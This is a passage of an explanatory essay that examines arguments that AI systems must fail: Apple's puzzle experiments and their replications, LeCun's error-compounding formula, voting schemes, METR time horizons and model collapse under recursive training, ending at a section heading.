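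Schlereth distanced himself from this and called his work the "non-microtubule version" of the critique, based on computability and information theory. His version avoids some speculative physics but doesn't explain what people have that algorithms lack. His argument needs such an explanation more than Penrose's did, because he concedes that human reasoning is just as limited.

Part of the disagreement is about how general AGI has to be. In Schlereth's essay, it must match or beat people on all cognitive tasks, so a single task that people reliably did better would disqualify it. In mita's summary of the first paper, AGI only has to act flexibly and competently in a wide range of human-like situations, so one such failure would hardly count. The commenter jemmyw thought that people don't meet the stricter standard themselves, because each person has to train for a long time in every new field.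 According to mita, Schlereth suggests narrowing the definition to economic activity or specific domains, with the goal of human-level performance within a practical range. Even if the barrier theorem were true, it wouldn't prevent a system from reaching that goal.

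## Accuracy collapse on hard puzzles

The experiment that Schlereth cites as evidence came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The team wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.
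- **Checker Jumping.** A row holds n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers. The player swaps the colours by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** A small boat has to carry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges n blocks into a given stack, and may move only the top block of any stack.

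Each model got the rules and had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The team collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek did as well as the reasoning versions, or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, and on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 18% of its eight-disk puzzles and practically none with nine. Accuracy collapsed on puzzles with much shorter solutions in Checker Jumping, at four checkers a side (24 moves), and in River Crossing, at three pairs (11 moves).

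The models' reasoning also got longer as the puzzles got harder, then got shorter near the point of collapse, even though most answers were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

Finally, the team added a solution algorithm to the prompt (the text given to the model) for two of the puzzles. Accuracy hardly changed, which is surprising, since following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. The Checker Jumping result is weaker, though, because the algorithm was a blind search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it still had to find the solution.

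### How other causes produce the same curve

The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it, so the number of moves is M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer while making the puzzle only slightly harder to understand.

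*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), an early reply to Apple, estimates that writing down one move takes about 10 tokens. The table uses that figure and a hypothetical model with a 0.5% chance of getting each move wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
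| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 13 disks, so its accuracy would drop to zero there even if it never made a mistake. The imaginary model has no token limit, but its accuracy falls from 86% to almost zero between five and ten disks. On a chart, either drop would look like a sudden loss of the ability to reason.

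The position of the first wrong move helps distinguish between these explanations. With eight disks, the models in Apple's study typically went wrong around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before they could have run out of room. A constant error rate doesn't fit well either. Claude almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 correct moves in a row, but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. An error rate of 2% per move would put the first mistake at about move 50 on average, but it would also spoil nearly half of the five-disk answers. Claude must therefore have made errors more often on larger puzzles, even in the opening moves.

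### Lawsen's objections and Apple's answers

Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, found one plain mistake. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They then limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that their conclusion stands because accuracy mostly collapses at three pairs, where a solution exists.

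The objection about output length has held up less well. Lawsen pointed to answers in which a model broke off a long list by saying "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In an early draft of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models repeat the whole list at every stage of their reasoning, which would fill 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen's corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, well above the observed collapse, and Lawsen now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. That may explain some incomplete answers, and perhaps the shorter reasoning, but it doesn't explain an illegal 40th move.

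Other critics blamed the randomness with which models normally choose each token. Apple's team switched it off in DeepSeek-R1, and the model then failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause. An accumulation of small errors could still explain the failure, because a model's most probable token can be wrong.

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the program. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately banned such tools. They compare the ban to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand the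 method. The ban is fair for studying what a model can do unaided, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether AI systems must break down, since anyone who needed 32,767 correct moves would let the model write a program.

### What the replications found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and corrected the faults. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks. Output length can't explain this, but accumulated errors could, because one wrong move among the 255 that eight disks require still ruined the attempt.

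They also let two copies of the model work on the puzzle by talking to each other. The pair did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks legally back and forth without making progress. But the two copies wrote more as the puzzle got harder, so the drop in reasoning that Apple reported depends at least partly on the set-up.

River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take 197 trips but are easier than their length suggests, because two pairs can row across and one pair can row back until everyone has crossed. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and there is no such routine to repeat. It had little trouble with boats for two, the size used in the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested failed to solve.

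The failure at around eight disks remained after the corrections. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether it shows a failure of reasoning. They asked three models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a rule that determines every move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the models did not have to work out a solution.

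Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each calculation is slightly off, and in long, repetitive text the errors push in the same direction until a wrong token wins. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which errors can go. For q = 2 it reduces to

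a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 1/10,000, for instance, accuracy is almost perfect at 31 moves, 46% at 127, 14% at 255 and 1% at 1,023. A constant error rate can't produce this long flat start followed by a steep drop.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while a formula that assumed independent errors fitted poorly. But a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many falling curves, and this one failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to add digit by digit. The idea behind the formula also led to an improvement, which is more persuasive evidence than the fit. When the prompt had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with a plain prompt. A change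 of notation shouldn't raise accuracy like this if the errors came from a fundamental limit on reasoning.

### Where the threshold stands now

By late 2025, the Tower of Hanoi was no longer very difficult for systems that split the work into single moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free run of over a million moves on a 20-disk puzzle.

Checker Jumping was harder. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a strategy that never requires backing up, and made a new call for each move with only the current position. The models almost never failed on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. When they failed, they had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Asking repeatedly and taking the most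 common answer didn't help on these moves, because the model kept making the same mistake.

Their remedy, LEAD, first prompts the model several times for the next move. If the answers differ, it prompts for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that conflicts with a move already made and takes a vote among the rest. This works because a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

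With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 a side, which takes 323 moves. The models in Apple's study had collapsed at 24 moves. GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens per solution at 17 checkers a side, compared with 0.6 million for one call per move.

These figures count against a structural reading of Apple's original test, because more computing power moved the threshold a long way, though only after someone had organised the extra computation well. The hard moves also differed largely between models, whereas one would expect models to fail in the same places if the puzzle itself imposed the limit. The figures don't set a new threshold for Apple's test, in which a model gets only the rules and writes the whole solution at once.

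### A bound on computation per token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) cites the accuracy collapse that Apple reported in support of a more general limit. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length, however hard the question is. In the paper's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or asked for the solution to an equation.

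They put the amount of computation at O(N²·d), where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The O means that the amount grows no faster than N²·d, apart from a constant factor. In Theorem 1, they state that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". In the proof, they cite the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less.

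That older theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish Theorem 1. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is matrix multiplication, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. For two 2-by-2 matrices that is eight multiplications, well within reach of a model that performs 109 billion operations. The example fails for large matrices too, because writing two n-by-n matrices into the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Another example is counting the strings of length k that can be formed from n tokens. Sikka and Sikka say this requires listing them all, but the answer is simply nᵏ.

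Their argument about checking has a similar gap. They claim that if a task needs n³ steps, checking the answer generally needs at least as many, so one agent can't reliably check another's work. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. One can check whether C = AB by picking a random list r of n zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications and catches a wrong C at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. For other tasks, such as proving that a route through many cities is the shortest possible, checking does seem to take a very large number of steps, but this is true for any computer.

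The larger problem is that a model doesn't have to answer in one token. If it writes T tokens of working first, the total computation grows roughly as (N + T)²·d, and T can be large. The model can also read its own working. To add two thousand-digit numbers, it can produce one digit at a time, each of which depends only on two input digits and a carry. Raju and Netrapalli cite several proofs that such intermediate steps enlarge what a transformer can compute. With exact arithmetic and unlimited working, a suitable transformer can carry out any algorithm. These are existence proofs, so they don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and real models have neither exact arithmetic nor unlimited working. But they do show that the limit on computation for one token doesn't apply to the whole answer.

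Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their bound, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later work. One of their reasons is that a single reasoning step may need too much computation. That is possible, but a model can often divide such a step into smaller ones. The other is that many tasks need far more reasoning than models have space for. This is true of listing every move for 15 disks, which would take about 328,000 tokens. But it can't explain Apple's results, because the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens and each move is easy to decide once one knows the method.

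Tools weaken the bound further. When a model writes a short program, the computer that runs it does the remaining work, so the amount of computation attention performs no longer limits the result. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, and mention composite systems as a way around the limits. But agents usually are composite systems, so Sikka and Sikka shouldn't have included them in the theorem.

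### Entropy in a finite puzzle

Posting as ICBTheory, Schlereth wrote that his entropy mechanism can explain Apple's results. But his concession about limited outcomes applies to Apple's puzzles, which are about as limited as a problem can be. The model receives the rules, the starting position and the goal, and nothing happens by chance.

An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi has 3⁸ = 6,561 positions, so even a model with no idea which position it was in would face at most 12.7 bits of entropy. Twelve disks, the most in Apple's revised study, give 19 bits, still below the 20 or so at which Schlereth suggested that compression fails. A distribution over a finite set of positions cannot have an infinite mean or infinite entropy, so his argument predicts no collapse on this puzzle at any size.

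Ranking the puzzles by entropy doesn't predict which ones the models fail either. River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128 positions, or 7 bits, and the models Apple tested failed at it. But the same models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves, which have around 10 bits. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models failed at River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

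The drop in reasoning also fits poorly with Schlereth's argument. The AI he imagines keeps calculating without end, whereas the models Apple tested wrote less as the puzzles became too hard.

To test the entropy argument, researchers would need two tasks with equally long answers and equally simple steps, one with heavy-tailed outcomes and one without. If models collapsed only on the heavy-tailed task, and more computing power didn't help, the result would support Schlereth's argument in a way that no puzzle in Apple's study could.

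## Errors that multiply over long tasks

A better-known argument for collapse needs neither heavy tails nor uncomputable problems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and takes each token as part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer out of the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

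(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun grants that training can make e smaller, but he thinks that nobody can remove the problem without giving up token-by-token generation. He was still making the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If e is 1%, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of containing no errors. If e is 0.1%, the chance is about 37%.

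Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln(1 − e).

For a success rate of 50%, the feasible task length H is 69 steps when the error rate per step e is 1%, 693 when e is 0.1% and 6,931 when e is 0.01%. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

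### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems satisfy the bridging assumption. Here, that assumption is that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, the model never recovers from an error, and only one path is correct.

If the error rate changes from step to step, the probability of an error-free run is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the chance of an error at step i if there were none before it. This product doesn't have to approach zero. If eᵢ = 1/(i + 1)², for example, errors become rarer as the run goes on, and the chance of an error-free run never drops below 50%. LeCun's conclusion holds if the error rate stays above some fixed positive level, however low, but the formula doesn't imply that it will.

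In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 99 runs out of 100 and gets every step wrong in the other run. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes a 1,000-step task 99% of the time.

The ability to correct errors makes an even bigger difference. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Suppose at each step a correct solution goes wrong with probability 1%, and the model repairs a wrong one with probability 10%. In the long run, the solution is correct 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91% of the time.

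LeCun could reply that a token the model later corrects doesn't take the answer outside the set of correct answers, because a correct answer may contain a false start. His definition also allows for tasks with many correct paths, since a token counts as an error only if it rules out all of them. But e is then the rate of unrecoverable errors only. These are rarer than visible mistakes and much harder to count, so we couldn't infer e from a 1% rate of visible mistakes.

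### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha's team tested whether the error rate is constant, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out intermediate steps.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn.

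Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, the models did worse than at the start, so length did some harm. They did worse still as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

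Models with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but earlier mistakes still lowered their accuracy. This self-conditioning starts only after a first error, so it can't lower the chance of an error-free run, and LeCun's formula describes only that chance. But it makes errors cluster, so an average error rate taken over long runs tends to overstate the risk of a first error.

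But Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns also reduced it in models that don't reason first. The effect therefore depends on how developers train and use a model, and Sinha's team say their findings describe current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

They also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out its steps, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. Among models that reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If each had a constant error rate, it would be about 1 in 540 additions for Gemini and 1 in 10,000 for GPT-5. Both models generate text token by token, so this alone can't explain where either fails.

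### Voting and shared errors

Engineers can also reduce errors without changing the model. Suppose a system makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. In the worst case, all wrong answers agree with one another, and the vote fails whenever at least two attempts are wrong. The probability of this is

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 1%, that is about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 74%. With five attempts per step, it rises to 99%. This takes three or five times as much computation, which is modest for such a large gain.

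The calculation depends heavily on the three attempts making errors independently. Suppose the error rate is still 1%, but one error in ten comes from a confusing step that misleads all three attempts at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 29% instead of 74%. More votes can remove the other errors, but the shared ones remain at 0.1% per step, so the chance of completing all 1,000 steps can never exceed 37%.

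Voting can even increase errors. If a model gets a step wrong more than half the time, and mostly in the same way, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé found this pattern of errors on a few Checker Jumping moves.

How often the system votes also matters. Sinha's team found that majority voting extended the runs only marginally when models did many additions in one turn. With a 1% error rate per step and 1,000 steps between votes, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be right, so there would rarely be a correct answer to vote for.

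### A million steps without an error

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi run took this approach to its limit, with a vote on every move. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe the run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program passed to the next call.

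The program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, the chance of completing s steps is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that accepted the first answer each time would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. At that error rate, adding one vote to the required lead allows a run about a thousand times longer with the same chance of success, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

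Shared errors were a real problem in the full run, though they hadn't appeared in a trial. In the trial, the model ran twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, when long or badly formatted answers were counted, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independence would predict. The model made about one mistake in 1,000 in its shorter answers, compared with roughly one in ten in those over 700 tokens. So the program discarded any answer that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens. That removed many of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

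The error rate per move also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. This fits the finding on self-conditioning, because no call contained a history of mistakes.

The run is a clear counterexample to the claim that systems built on autoregressive models must go wrong on long tasks. LeCun's formula may still describe a single model call, but it doesn't describe a system that corrects errors between calls. But the result covers only a narrow kind of task. Unlike someone debugging a large program, the system had a strategy in its prompt that determined every move, and the experimenters had already divided the work into steps.

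### The half-life of an agent

Most work doesn't come in equal, countable steps. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they timed experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents (models with tools that act over many steps), and fitted a curve of the agents' success against human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizon refers to human working time, and the agent itself usually takes several times less.

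Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that LeCun's type of formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens, fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve did. In this model, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it reaches a given minute's worth of the task, it is as likely to fail there as in any other minute's worth it reaches. The agent's 50% horizon T is then its half-life, so it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in sixteen four-hour tasks.

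The model also predicts that higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of METR's results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

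The model did not fit people's results. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have reduced their success rate to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Newer analyses had used the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/c)^κ), where t is task length, c sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means the hazard falls as the task goes on. κ was estimated at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. If κ is 0.7, an agent completes 16% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant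 hazard. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, it completes 87%, compared with 93% under a constant hazard.

That doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but the average success rate drops to 45% in the first hour, mostly because of the hard tasks. Between the fourth and fifth hours it drops only from 25% to 21%, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to the original paper.

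In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the usual success curves can't separate the two explanations, and proposes a test based on repeated runs. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the agent faces two hours of risk either way. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs should be more likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed.

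When Zhao applied the test to METR's data, it didn't show a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data sets, the hazard appeared to rise for five leading models. In the newer one, it appeared to rise for most leading models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also requires assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task that continues. If tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people, the hazard will appear to rise even if it doesn't. Zhao is the paper's only author and acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the derivation, so the result needs independent checking.

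The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

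METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides stronger evidence against independent errors. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same risk, nearly all of them would have had mixed results. More attempts might help on the tasks with mixed results, but they won't help on those the agent always fails.

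### Where the horizons stand

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart shows a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

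In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A figure in that range shows that a model completes most of METR's tasks, but gives little indication of how much further it could go.

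METR also reports 80% horizons and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be three hours.

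In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

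Results from everyday work may also lag behind METR's trend. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the 80% horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that trend implied. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is rarely true of research in a company.

Even so, the rise in time horizons since 2023 shows that the autoregressive design does not permanently limit models to the level of the early ones. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are both autoregressive, but on Ord's constant-hazard model, GPT-4's four-minute horizon corresponds to a 16% risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, and Opus 4.6's horizon to about 0.1%.

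The rise doesn't refute the weaker claim that reliability falls as tasks get longer. LeCun's formula allows any horizon if e is small enough, and METR's curves still slope downwards for every model. Even a 50% horizon of 12 hours may be too short for someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100. On the half-life model, an agent with that horizon is that reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

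## Models trained on their own output

Errors can also build up from one model to the next. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, which now contains a lot of AI-written text, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. The decline that can follow, called model collapse, has better support than the other claims discussed so far. Valid proofs show that it happens under certain conditions, and researchers have produced it in real models. The dispute is about whether developers train models under those conditions and what counts as collapse.

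### How rare events disappear

Suppose a corpus of a million sentences mentions a rare disease once. A model learns the frequency of every sentence perfectly and writes a new corpus of a million sentences. The next model trains only on that corpus and writes another, and so on. The chance that the first new corpus never mentions the disease is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ with n = 1,000,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't, the next model gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Even if the new corpus mentions the disease two or three times, any later corpus could still omit it.

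| Mentions in the original corpus | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, with probability 1, this process eventually produces a corpus that consists of one sentence repeated a million times. Every later round reproduces that corpus. The chance that a given sentence is the one that remains equals its share of the original corpus.

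This result is asymptotic, and total collapse would take a very large number of rounds. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of research on model collapse, says the expected number is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. That can't be right for very varied distributions, because geneticists study the same process as genetic drift, and in their model the average number of rounds is never more than about twice the number of samples, however many outcomes there are at the start. Even with this correction, nobody will live to see total collapse by this route, since *Position* cites an estimate of a quadrillion tokens of available text. The rarest material, however, starts to disappear in the first round.

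Besides finite samples, two other sources of error can add to the loss. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, or the training procedure may have its own bias.

### The Gaussian example

The same thing happens to a model that consists of just two numbers, the mean and variance of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The first model has mean 0 and variance 1. Each later model is fitted to n samples from the previous one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable.

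The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this average comes out too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. After t rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With n = 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and 0.004% after 1,000. With n = 10,000, about 99% is left after 100 rounds. Larger samples slow the loss, but no fixed sample size stops it.

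Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, and Shumailov's team proved their theorem for this corrected estimate. If the sample size is fixed and the data come only from the previous model, then as the number of rounds grows, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared distance between the fitted and the original distribution grows without limit. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the symbols for the second condition and left the results unchanged.

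The variance vanishes even though the correction keeps its average across runs at exactly 1, because the variance is multiplied by a random factor each round. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50%, for example, leaves 75% of the original variance. With n = 100, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1.

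The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance. For two normal distributions in one dimension, the square of this distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. As Schaeffer's team points out, the distance diverges because the mean drifts away from its starting point, not because the tails vanish. The expected squared drift after t rounds is t/n.

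Even this result describes an average over many runs. In a single run, the steps of the mean shrink along with the variance, so the mean converges to a finite value with probability 1. The average grows without limit only because the variance becomes enormous in increasingly rare runs. With the uncorrected maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the expected squared distance never exceeds 2. The loss of variance is therefore a much more robust result than the unlimited growth in expected distance.

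### What happened to a language model

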